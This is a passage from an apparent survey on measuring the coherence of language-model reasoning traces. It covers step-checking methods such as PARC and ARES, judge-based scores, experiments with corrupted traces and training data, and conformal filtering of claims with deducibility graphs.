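| GPT-3.5-turbo, CommonsenseQA | 61.60% | 71.60% | 72.70% | 72.20% |

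The standard version beat self-consistency in eight of the twelve cases, tied in one and did worse in three. Many of the differences are small, and on a set of 500 questions, one percentage point is five questions. The lightweight version did better than the standard one in half the cases, which is surprising if examining more split points gives a better estimate of reasoning quality.

Sun and colleagues also used the selected solutions as worked examples in prompts. With five such examples, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 49.6% to 63.4%, the largest gain in the experiment. FACT-E had the best result in eight of twelve cases, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.2% to 92.2%.

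These results show that FACT-E can be useful for choosing solutions. They are weaker evidence that it measures the connections between steps, because C includes the judge's assessment of the answer. A gain in accuracy could come from C even if F contributed little.

### Measures that rely on the final answer

Other measures that appear to assess reasoning also draw on the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use several traces for the same question to predict whether a response is wrong. The FORCE test replaced each final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. The REMOVE test deleted the steps that state the answer. A detector that relies on the reasoning should keep working in both tests.

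Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong response a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. One detector, RACE, combines coherence within a trace with agreement between traces, uncertainty about the answer, and the match between the reasoning and the answer. On graduate-level science questions answered by Gemma-3-27B, its AUC was 59.0% under REMOVE but 24.3% under FORCE. Some change is reasonable, since a pasted-in answer may no longer match the reasoning. But 24.3% means the detector usually ranked right responses as riskier than wrong ones.

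Zollicoffer and colleagues propose an alternative, TRACT, which computes simple statistics from the words in a trace. Its AUC in the same setting was 73.9% under both tests, partly because TRACT discards the answer announcement before computing the statistics. Its "coherence" features are the frequency of question marks, the number of words per step, and the share of steps no longer than the one before. These may be useful signs that a model is struggling, but none of them measures whether a step has the support it needs.

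### Checking each step against its premises

A judge that reads a whole trace can also be misled by an earlier error. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The solution miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, makes an arithmetic mistake to reach 5x = 9x − 20, and then correctly solves this equation to get x = 5. A judge may accept the last step because it follows from the equation before it. The step is valid, but the solution hasn't established that x = 5, because that equation is wrong.

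*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) separates these two questions. Its method, PARC, first asks a language model which earlier steps each step relies on. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so the step can't be verified if any of them is removed. In the paper's worked example, the premises of claim 8 are claims 4 and 7.

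The method then checks each step in three ways:

1. A language model reads the step alone and looks for a mathematical error.
2. A language model reads the step with its premises and looks for a logical inconsistency.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passes the first two checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an accumulation error.

Claim 8 is an accumulation error, since the addition is right but the value of q is wrong. Claim 7 contains the original error, which Mukherjee and colleagues call a native error. A model checking claim 7 alone would probably miss it, because "q = −16.5" shows no calculation. The model would have to compare it with the equation in claim 6. With different labels on claims 7 and 8, a user can see where to start the repair.

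The method depends on finding the right premises. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well models do this on PERL, a dataset they built from GSM8K, MATH and two other sets of math problems, with solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B. They measured recall, the share of true premises that a model found, and precision, the share of its proposed premises that were right. Recall matters more because a step may be impossible to verify if even one premise is missing.

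When asked for all the premises of a step at once, Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 97.6% on GSM8K and 96.8% on MATH, and GPT-4o had a recall of 94.4% and 89.8%. Llama's precision was 81.3% and 69.8%, so about three in ten of the premises it proposed on MATH were unnecessary. Asking about each pair of steps separately takes many more queries (28 for an eight-step solution) and worked less well for GPT-4o-mini, whose recall on solutions with artificially inserted errors fell from 86.7% to 54.0%.

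Mukherjee and colleagues report that models identified errors more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, when they checked each step against only its premises rather than the whole preceding trace. But their method, PARC, has no label for a missing premise. If an editor deleted claim 2, the earlier steps would no longer contain all the premises that claim 3 needs. PARC would have to label claim 3 a logical inconsistency or leave it unflagged.

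ARES, a method developed by You and colleagues, goes through the claims in order and tests each one only against the information in the question and the earlier claims that have passed. An entailment model estimates the probability that the claim follows from them. For example, given that Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting, the model might assign a probability of 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run.

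Because the test gives probabilities, ARES runs through the trace many times instead of deciding once whether to keep or discard each claim. A claim with a probability of 0.85 stays available as a premise in about 85% of the runs. Each claim's score is its average probability over all the runs.

Suppose that the entailment model gives claim 7 of the worked example a probability of 0.1 and has no doubts about claims 1 to 6. Suppose also that it gives claim 8 a probability of 0.95 when claim 7 is available and 0.05 when it isn't. The expected score for claim 8 is:

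0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

A method that always kept claim 7 would give claim 8 a score of 0.95. ARES gives it a low score because its support is doubtful.

You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. To estimate the scores of m claims to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that every estimate is that close, the number of runs N must satisfy:

N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For eight claims, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives 289 runs. The guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. If the entailment model consistently accepts bad inferences, more runs will produce a more precise estimate of a misleading score. The entailment model also determines how ARES treats omissions. A strong model might work out the expression in the deleted claim 2 and still accept claim 3.

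The following results are F1 scores on PRMBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with labelled errors. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | What it uses to judge a claim | With GPT-4o-mini | With Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | The whole trace, with all steps judged together | 0.643 | 0.675 |
| ARES | The question and earlier claims that passed | 0.640 | 0.636 |
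| Entailment model | The question and all earlier claims | 0.596 | 0.641 |
| *ROSCOE*, source version | Pairwise comparison with the question | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| *ReCEval*, within steps | Information inside the step | 0.568 | 0.554 |
| *ROSCOE*, self version | Pairwise comparison with other steps | 0.489 | 0.446 |
| Entailment model | The question only | 0.484 | 0.530 |
| *ReCEval*, between steps | Pairwise comparison with earlier steps | 0.465 | 0.433 |

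ARES and the ordinary LLM judge performed about equally well when run with GPT-4o-mini, but the judge did better with Qwen3-4B. The older pairwise methods did much worse, which makes sense because a step often needs several premises together. For example, neither claim 4 nor claim 7 alone is enough to support claim 8.

On DeltaBench, another benchmark, ARES scored 0.708 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.699 for the entailment model that used all earlier claims. With Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 0.498, below the 0.579 for the entailment model that used only the question. The large gains came on very long artificial chains designed to contain propagated errors, where ARES reached an F1 score of 90.3%, 27.6 points ahead. You and colleagues report an average of 72.1% across all four benchmarks, 8.2 points ahead. Discarding unsound claims therefore seems to help most when errors carry through many steps,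 provided that the model doing the checking is good enough.

### Can one evaluator measure several criteria?

Researchers often use the same evaluator for different criteria, or train it on one criterion and test it on another. Lee and Hockenmaier examined published results from three benchmarks to see whether evaluators that do well on one criterion also do well on others.

REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, labels groundedness and validity separately. Evaluators that did well on one didn't reliably do well on the other. A standard inference model was accurate on groundedness but more than 10 points behind the LLM judges on validity. This is a problem for *ROSCOE* and *ReCEval*, which both use such models to assess inferences.

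Performance transferred much better between validity and coherence. Lee and Hockenmaier represented validity with PRMBench's category for steps that contradict each other, and coherence with its category for missing premises, assumptions or conditions. Process reward models and LLM judges that were good at finding one kind of error were usually good at finding the other. This could mean that the two tasks require similar skills, or that stronger models are better at both. Lee and Hockenmaier caution that a high correlation doesn't make the criteria the same.

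One comparison of validity and utility used ProcessBench, where people marked errors in the steps, and a test of how well an evaluator picks solutions with correct answers. The relationship was weaker than for validity and coherence, with an R² of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Among evaluators built on the same underlying model, those trained to predict the final answer were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on validity labels, so a reward model trained only on final answers is a risky choice for checking steps. Training on examples that scored well on both validity and utility produced a strong evaluator.

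### Comparisons with human judgements

Lee and Hockenmaier list *ROSCOE* and *ReCEval* among the works that report correlations with human judgements. *ROSCOE*'s agreement with human judgements was uneven. In one version of the suite, correlations between the score for missing steps and human annotations ranged from −0.56 to 0.62 across comparisons. A negative value means the score tended to move in the wrong direction.

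Şenol and colleagues report no human check of RQEval's coherence score. Two annotators checked whether reworded questions kept their meaning, but this was for the robustness score. Şenol and colleagues also cite earlier work by Becerra-Monsalve and colleagues, in which measures based on inference models correlated with human judgements at 0.453 at most and had trouble detecting higher-level reasoning errors.

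If coherence means that each step's preconditions have been supplied, the closest test is PRMBench's category for missing premises, which has about 150 annotated examples. Researchers have used it to compare process reward models and LLM judges. The overall PRMBench scores for ARES combine this category with eight others, so they don't show how well ARES finds missing premises. PERL's labels record premises and types of error, but not whether a reader would find a step sufficiently explained. Sun and colleagues used no human participants for FACT-E, and Zollicoffer and colleagues compared TRACT and RACE with the correctness of the original answers.

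Better labels would help, but no measure can match every set of human labels when research teams disagree about which steps are necessary. For example, Dalvi and colleagues disagreed with Ott and colleagues about whether an obvious step in WorldTree V2 was necessary.

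## Can reasoning be coherent and wrong, or true and incoherent?

Reasoning can be coherent and wrong, or true and incoherent. Claim 8 of the eight-claim solution has the support it needs but is false. Deleting claims 2, 7 and 8 leaves only true claims but creates a gap before claim 3. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example in which a filter leaves this gap because it scores each claim on its own.

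It is harder to say how often models' written reasoning is coherent but wrong, or true but incoherent. Most studies measure coherence in ways that partly depend on correctness, or use labels too loose to show whether each step is supported.

### The four combinations

Two edits to the worked example, deleting claim 2 and cutting off the false claims at the end, are enough to produce every combination.

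| | Every claim is true | Some claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| **Every step has what it needs** | Claims 1 to 6 | Claims 1 to 8 |
| **A step lacks something it needs** | Claims 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Claims 1 and 3 to 8 |

Only the narrower meaning of coherence allows a fully supported list to contain false claims, because coherent factuality rules them out.

A solver can also derive a true claim from a false one. For example, a solver could conclude from the wrong value in claim 7 that q is negative. That is correct, since the true value, −21.5, is also negative, but the solution gives the reader no good reason to believe it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give a similar example from another solution and say that the true claim detracts from its coherent part. A judge who checks claims one at a time would accept such a claim.

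Models also write true statements without support. *Filtered Reasoning Score* includes a physics question about three interacting spins, which can each point up or down. The question asks for the partition function, a weighted sum over all possible arrangements. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, gave the right formula, Z = 2e^(3Jβ) + 6e^(−Jβ). The 2 comes from the two arrangements in which all three spins agree, and the 6 comes from the six in which one differs. The model didn't show this, and instead repeated for about 6,000 characters that it would produce its final answer.

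### Do ratings of coherence and factuality differ?

The same study rated traces from nine open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. "Faithfulness" in this rubric means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts.

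The researchers compared the scores across all 54 combinations of model and benchmark. Coherence, faithfulness and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, where 1 means two scores rank the combinations in the same order. Factuality had rank correlations of only 0.35 to 0.61 with the other three.

The correlations could be high because a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave all four scores in one response, so one obvious flaw could lower several of them. The rubric makes this more likely because its criteria overlap. For example, an unexplained jump loses points under faithfulness as a logical leap and under coherence as missing connecting logic. The judge also had the correct answer, so a wrong answer might have lowered scores that were meant to assess the steps.

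A shared bias doesn't explain why factuality is different, because it should have raised factuality's correlations as well. The choice of benchmarks might explain the difference. Most of the questions are arithmetic, and the researchers note that traces rarely contained invented facts or misread the problem. If most traces get similar factuality scores, those scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

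The rubric's definition of factuality matters even more, because it covers whether statements are correct and grounded in the problem but puts wrong calculations under utility. Claims 7 and 8 of the worked example would therefore lose points mainly for utility, which had a correlation of at least 0.90 with coherence. The low correlations suggest that a fluent trace may contain a misreading of the question or an invented fact, but they don't show that coherence is independent of truth in general.

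Scores for individual traces show that the judge can score factuality and coherence differently. One question asks how many pages Frank reads per day if he finishes a 249-page book in three days. Phi-4-Reasoning divided 249 by 3, got 83, and then repeated its final answer for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave this trace 5 for factuality but 1 for coherence because of the repetition. The solution is still coherent under the definition based on preconditions, since the question supplies both numbers.

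The physics trace lacks support, and it scored 2 for coherence. It scored only 3 for factuality, although its formula is right. Unsupported assumptions lower the factuality score under the rubric, so the missing derivation may have lowered both scores.

Human ratings don't resolve this question. Ten people each scored 50 traces, and 78% of their scores were within one point of the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But these figures pool the four criteria, and each person gave all four scores to the same trace, so a single flaw could have influenced several of their scores too. No two people rated the same trace, so the study can't show how well people agree with each other. A stronger test would change one property at a time, for example by deleting claim 2 from one copy of a solution and altering a number in another, and would use a separate judge for each criterion.

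The study mainly aimed to rate the traces in which a model is most confident. A program collects 16 traces per problem and measures confidence by averaging the probabilities of the least likely tenth of the tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time). It keeps the most confident 10% of traces, and the judge scores a sample of them. Each score s becomes (s − 1)/4, and the Filtered Reasoning Score is the average over the four criteria and all the sampled traces. The trace about Frank's book scored 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility, 1 for coherence and 5 for factuality, for an average of 0.31, or 31 out of 100.

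Models with similar accuracy could have very different scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both solved 63.6% of the MATH problems, but their scores on that benchmark were 94.0 and 77.5. Averaged over all six benchmarks, Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces had the right answer 79.3% of the time, slightly more than the DeepSeek model's 77.1%. Yet Phi-4-Reasoning scored 69.7 and the DeepSeek model 88.5.

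The researchers attribute Phi-4-Reasoning's low score to loops like the one in the trace about Frank's book. A repeated phrase is easy to predict, so repetition raises measured confidence while lowering the judge's scores. The result is good evidence that a right answer can come with a poor trace, but weaker evidence that the steps before the answer lacked support.

### How often do flawed traces mislead another model?

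Aggarwal and colleagues tested how models respond to wrong reasoning that still looks like a serious attempt. Four models, called senders, solved questions from four benchmarks. Each sender then rewrote each of its solutions to include one fatal logical error, keeping the length and tone but leaving out the final answer. Seven other models, called receivers, answered each question first without the corrupted trace and then with it. This part of the study used only questions that all four senders had answered correctly.

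Two people and a language model checked whether 1,000 of the corrupted traces were coherent. All three agreed on 925 and judged 698 of those (75.5%) coherent. The standard was loose, since any recognisable attempt at the question passed. The result shows that models can write plausible wrong solutions on request, but it does not show that each step in those solutions had its preconditions met.

Aggarwal and colleagues measured harm by taking the questions a receiver had answered correctly on its own and calculating the share it got wrong after reading a corrupted trace. The table compares this share with how often receivers disagreed with a sender after reading its original trace.

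| Benchmark | Correct answers lost with a corrupted trace | Disagreement with the sender after an original trace |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 49.2% | 3.4% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 40.4% | 4.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29.9% | 19.5% |

Receivers rarely disagreed with the original traces on arithmetic, so the inserted errors probably caused most of the losses there. On the science and commonsense questions, receivers often gave a different answer even with unaltered traces, so some of the losses might have happened without the inserted errors. Mistral-7B accounts for much of this disagreement, since it matched the senders' answers on only 42% of ARC-Challenge and 33% of CommonsenseQA. The comparison is rough because the last column covers every question in each benchmark, including those the senders got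 wrong.

Larger receivers weren't reliably less vulnerable to corrupted traces. The 14-billion-parameter Phi4 lost 27% of its correct answers on GSM8K, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama3.1 lost 36%. The choice of sender mattered more. Traces from Phi4-Reasoning made receivers lose 77% of their correct answers on GSM8K, compared with 15% for traces from DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 often returned a correct trace when instructed to produce a corrupted one, which mostly explains its low figure.

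Memorised benchmark questions don't seem to explain the results. Aggarwal and colleagues had another model write 250 new questions in the style of each benchmark, and the losses were similar, at 50.1% for the GSM8K-style questions and 42.7% for the SVAMP-style questions.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. The four senders' separate figures for GSM8K average about 41%, not 49.2%, although every sender was paired with every receiver. Some receivers also had few correct answers to lose. Gemma2-2B, for example, had correctly answered only 40 of the 833 eligible GSM8K questions on its own.

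The experiment also can't show how much the appearance of coherence contributed. Aggarwal and colleagues don't give separate rates for the traces that passed the coherence check and those that failed it, so some receivers may have gone wrong because a trace was confusing. They also instructed receivers to answer "using the logic provided", so a receiver that followed a bad trace was following instructions. A model instructed to check the trace first might have done better.

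### Does training make traces more coherent?

Samineni and colleagues studied whether rewarding a model for right answers also improves its reasoning steps. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. GPT-4o then translated the model's solutions into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, and labelled any errors. A solution counted as coherent only if it had no errors.

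Samineni and colleagues report coherence of about 85% on problems that the model solved only after training, compared with 0% before training. On problems it solved both before and after, they report coherence of up to 96% after training.

The untrained model's 0% is true by construction, because Samineni and colleagues counted a trace as coherent only if its final answer was right, and the model had answered every problem in this group wrongly. It would have scored 0% even if its only mistake had been in the last line of each solution. The 85% shows that GPT-4o found no errors in most of the newly correct solutions, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning improved.

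The same rule prevents the study from finding reasoning that is coherent but ends in a wrong answer. Samineni and colleagues conclude that training improves local coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. That may be true, but a measure that gives no credit to traces with wrong answers can't provide evidence for it.

Problems that the model solved both before and after training allow a fairer comparison, and coherence was higher after training there too. Some of this improvement could come from the way the study combines several attempts. If a model makes k attempts and c of them reach the right answer, the problem counts as coherent when at least one of those c traces is free of errors. If each has a probability r of being free of errors, independently of the others, the chance of success is:

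1 − (1 − r)^c

Suppose r is 0.5 both before and after training. The chance rises from 75% with two right answers before training to 99.6% with eight afterwards, although the individual traces are no better. The study also found an improvement in results based on a single attempt, which this problem doesn't affect.

GPT-4o's labels are a more serious weakness. They matched human labels only 57.8% of the time on a test set of 100 traces without errors and 25 for each type of error. The study lists four types, so the set had 200 traces, and a judge that called every one error-free would have been right 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement is about the formatting of the final answer, which has no bearing on coherence. Even so, a judge this inaccurate can't reliably show whether coherence is 85% or considerably higher or lower.

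Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained the same type of small model on the same problems but varied the reward. They used the usual outcome reward, given for a correct final answer, and a process reward. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as that solution. Some models were trained on a weighted mixture of the two.

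| Reward during training | Right answers (1,319 questions) | Valid traces (45 questions) | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13% | 56% | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 77% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 84% |

In this study, a valid trace contains no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps, so the term covers both validity and coherence. The process reward alone produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid traces. In the paper's results, the outcome reward led to better steps than the process reward, and to traces closer in length to the reference solutions. The abstract states the opposite on both points.

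Rewarding the steps made the traces worse. The process reward compares each step with the reference separately and doesn't check whether earlier steps introduced the quantities that step uses. If claim 2 were missing from the worked example, claims 3 to 6 could still earn full marks. The traces also became longer, differing from the reference solutions by an average of 6.49 steps, which gave the model more opportunities to contradict itself. GPT-4o found frequent contradictions when it labelled the errors in these traces.

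Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, and the validity figures are based on 45 questions. The 22% for the process reward represents 10 valid traces, compared with 18 for the outcome reward and 27 for the mixture. For its accuracy score, the untrained model answered without writing out any steps, so that score isn't directly comparable with those in the other rows. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that accuracy and trace quality can move in opposite directions in a very small model.

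### Can models learn from false or disordered examples?

Researchers have also corrupted the examples that models learn from to test whether truth or order matters more. In Wang and colleagues' prompt experiments, disordered examples did more harm than invalid ones.

Their other tests suggest that order mattered mainly for the text around the numbers and equations. Shuffling that text lowered accuracy a lot, but shuffling only the numbers and equations had much less effect. Relevance mattered even more. Examples whose reasoning had nothing to do with their questions led to lower accuracy on GSM8K than examples with no reasoning.

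*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) summarises earlier research as showing that invalid examples have "little effect". That is fair if the comparison is with disordered examples, but the loss of 9 percentage points that Wang and colleagues found is still substantial.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with training data in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces with correct answers, generated by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces and tested each resulting model on four sets of mathematics problems.

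| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Undamaged traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

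(The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but its four separate scores average 54.2%.)

Training on traces with wrong answers or corrupted digits lowered the model's score by only a few points, as long as some of the digits were right. Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training, although the steps themselves were unchanged and largely sound. The model trained on fully shuffled traces also produced disordered reasoning. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider, and it referred to calculations it had never made.

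Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. But their comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because replacing digits with random ones also damages the links between steps. If "p = 8" in claim 4 became "p = 3" but the 8 in claim 8 stayed the same, nothing would explain where that 8 came from. The corruption preserved the wording and the sequence of attempts, checks and corrections. The model may have learned this pattern even though many of the calculations no longer fitted together.

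Several other features of the experiment limit what it shows about coherence. A "step" here was a long stretch of text that ended where the model changed direction or checked its work, not a single claim. The shuffled traces kept a clean write-up of the solution at the end. Training on traces with steps deleted also taught the model to write shorter responses, which could have lowered its accuracy. Replacing steps with ones from other traces kept the length about the same, which largely avoids this problem, and it lowered accuracy even more.

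*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on maze-solving traces that a program can check in full. According to Samineni and colleagues' summary, the validity of a trace had no correlation with whether the final answer was right. The paper's subtitle, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Reasonless Intermediate Tokens*, implies more broadly that text can help a model reach an answer without making sense as reasoning.

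The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues changed the training traces and measured the effect on accuracy. The maze study compared the traces that models write with the answers that follow. A model could benefit from orderly training examples and still write invalid traces before correct answers. The tasks are also very different, since a maze solver can use a fixed procedure, while a competition problem may require the model to notice a mistake and try another approach.

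*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) suggests why traces might help a model even when people find them hard to read. The researchers trained models on tasks such as multiplying two five-digit numbers, using traces that contained only numbers and symbols. Removing the other text had little effect on accuracy, and they conclude that the main function of a trace is to store intermediate results. Such a trace might still be coherent in the sense of supplying preconditions, because it keeps each number that a later calculation needs.

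*State over Tokens* (2025) takes the idea further by distinguishing "reasoning tokens", the symbols that a model writes and then uses as input, from "reasoning text", the meaning that a reader finds in them. According to the paper, the tokens have to carry the state of the computation because a language model keeps no other working record from one token to the next. They could do this even if the sentences they form are false or out of order. The wrong value in claim 7 might therefore lead a model to −8.5, as it would a human reader, or the model might be using the tokens in a way the sentence doesn't reveal.

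## How can unsupported claims be removed without breaking the argument?

One way to fix a trace that contains errors is to delete the doubtful claims and keep the rest. In the worked example, the best edit would delete claims 7 and 8 and keep claims 1 to 6. An automatic filter may not find this edit, because it has only a rough estimate of how doubtful each claim is. It may keep a false claim or delete a true one that a later claim depends on.

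### Filtering claims one at a time

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a filter that treats each claim separately. A language model (GPT-4 in their experiments) splits a response into claims. A program gives each claim a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. The language model then merges the remaining claims into a new text.

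This approach suits biographies. One GPT-4 response described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a Romanian political activist and historian, and named his political party. The filtered version removed the party but kept his dates, his activism and his origins in Bessarabia, and a reader can understand the dates without knowing the party.

To score the claims, GPT-4 answers the same question five more times and counts how many of the new answers contain each claim. Claims that appear in more answers get higher scores, although a model can also repeat a mistake. Five answers allow only six different counts, so Mohri and Hashimoto break ties with a confidence rating from GPT-4.

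Rubin-Toles and colleagues use the same counts but reverse them, so a high number means high risk. The table below gives invented risks for the worked example, on a finer scale than five answers would allow. It also lists the earlier claims that each claim uses directly.

| Claim | Risk | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2 | 0.05 | None |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | 0.50 | None |
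| 3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 0.20 | 1 and 2 |
| 4. p = 8 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | 0.10 | None |
| 6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 0.10 | 1 and 5 |
| 7. q = −16.5 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 8. p + q = −8.5 | 0.80 | 4 and 7 |

Claim 2 could plausibly get a high risk score even though it is true, because the other answers might reach p = 8 by a different method without including that expression for the slope.

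With a threshold of 0.20, the filter keeps claims 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. It has removed both false claims, so the result counts as a success by the standard of claim-by-claim factuality. But deleting claim 2 has left the familiar gap before claim 3, as it does in the opening figure of the paper by Rubin-Toles and colleagues. (An appendix to the paper appears to have the labels on the two filtered versions reversed, since the list headed "coherent" is the one without claim 2.)

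### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

The threshold of 0.20 was arbitrary. A user would rather choose an error rate, such as one faulty output in five, and have a program work out the threshold. The program can't do this from the risks alone, because they aren't probabilities. Claims with a risk of 0.20 might be false half the time or almost never.

Conformal prediction solves this problem with labelled past cases, called calibration cases. The version that these filters use, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

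1. Fix the method for scoring claims.
2. Collect n calibration cases in which people have labelled the errors.
3. For each case, calculate how strict the filter has to be to produce an acceptable output. This number is the case's non-conformity score.
4. Sort the n scores and find the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. Here α is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

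The program then applies that level of strictness, called q, to every new case. With nine calibration cases and α = 0.2, q is the eighth smallest score, because (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8.

This works if the nine old cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. If it takes one of the lowest eight places, it is no greater than q, and the filter is strict enough. This happens with probability 8/10, which is the 80% that the user asked for.

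The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because the new case also has a place in the ranking. With ten calibration cases and a target success rate of 80%, the formula gives the ninth smallest score. The new case falls at or below that score with a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. Using the eighth smallest score would lower the probability to 8/11, or about 73%, which misses the target. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes this adjustment as a slight finite-sample correction.

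A small calibration set also limits how low α can go. With nine cases and α = 0.05, the formula requires the tenth smallest score, but there are only nine. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore require α to be at least 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 for nine cases. Using α = 0.05 requires at least 19 cases.

The guarantee holds even when the risk scores are poor, including for the random scores that Mohri and Hashimoto include among their baselines. But with poor scores, false claims often get low risk scores, so calibration produces a strict threshold and the filter deletes many true claims as well.

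The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. A filter calibrated on school arithmetic has no guarantee on olympiad problems, because the new cases are likely to be harder than the old ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), whose tests included mathematics problems, found that independent filtering often missed its target when the calibration data came from a different source. The scoring method must also stay fixed during calibration. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the simplest way to justify the guarantee is to assume that any data used to develop the method are independent of both the calibration cases and the new case.

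### Why deletion is safe for facts but not for arguments

Conformal prediction usually returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it to text by treating a statement as the set of more specific statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers the full answer, "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky", along with every other possible birthplace in the state. A less specific statement covers more possibilities, so it is more likely to be true.

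Deleting a claim makes a text less specific. If each claim is true or false regardless of the others, deletion can remove an error but never create one, so a stricter filter is always at least as safe.

Removing a claim from an argument can leave later claims without support. Claims 1 to 6 are coherently factual, meaning that each can be deduced from the question, the ground truth and the claims before it. If claim 2 is deleted, claim 3 can no longer be deduced this way. A stricter threshold, which removes more claims, can therefore make a coherent output incoherent, so the filter needs a record of which claims rely on which.

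### Ideal and approximate deducibility graphs

Rubin-Toles and colleagues keep this record in a deducibility graph, a diagram with an arrow from each claim to those that rely on it. In the worked example, the arrows match the "Uses" column of the table above, so claim 3 has arrows from claims 1 and 2. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or indirectly. Claim 4's ancestors are claims 1, 2 and 3, although only claim 3 points to it directly.

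The graph must not contain loops, since two claims can't each rely on the other. A list that puts each claim after its ancestors is called a topological order. The original order of the eight claims is one of several.

An ideal deducibility graph also has a starting point that represents the question and the ground truth. Someone with perfect knowledge could build it in layers. Claims 1, 2 and 5 follow from the question, so they form the first layer. Claims 3 and 6 follow from those three, and claim 4 follows from claim 3. The construction stops there because claims 7 and 8 don't follow from anything in the graph.

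An ideal graph would make risk scores and calibration unnecessary. A program could output every claim connected to the starting point (here, claims 1 to 6). But building such a graph requires knowing which claims are deducible, which is the problem the filter is meant to solve.

The method instead uses an approximate deducibility graph, which shows only what each claim relies on, whether or not the inference is sound. It has no starting point and doesn't identify the false claims. The arrow from claim 6 to claim 7 belongs in this graph because the solver used the equation in claim 6 to get q. It doesn't belong in the ideal graph, because −16.5 doesn't follow from that equation.

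Rubin-Toles and colleagues use GPT-4o to produce the approximate graph. They give it the question, the numbered claims and two worked examples, and ask for a table of zeros and ones that records both implicit and explicit links. Each row represents a claim, and a 1 marks an earlier claim that it relies on. Claim 3 of the worked example relies on claims 1 and 2, so its row would be 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

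They also ask the model to ignore whether the claims are correct. One example in the prompt wrongly factors x² + 2x + 15 as (x + 3)(x − 5), and the prompt's commentary gives the correct version as (x − 3)(x + 5), which is also wrong because it equals x² + 2x − 15. This mistake doesn't affect the arrows in the example, because each claim still relies on the one before it.

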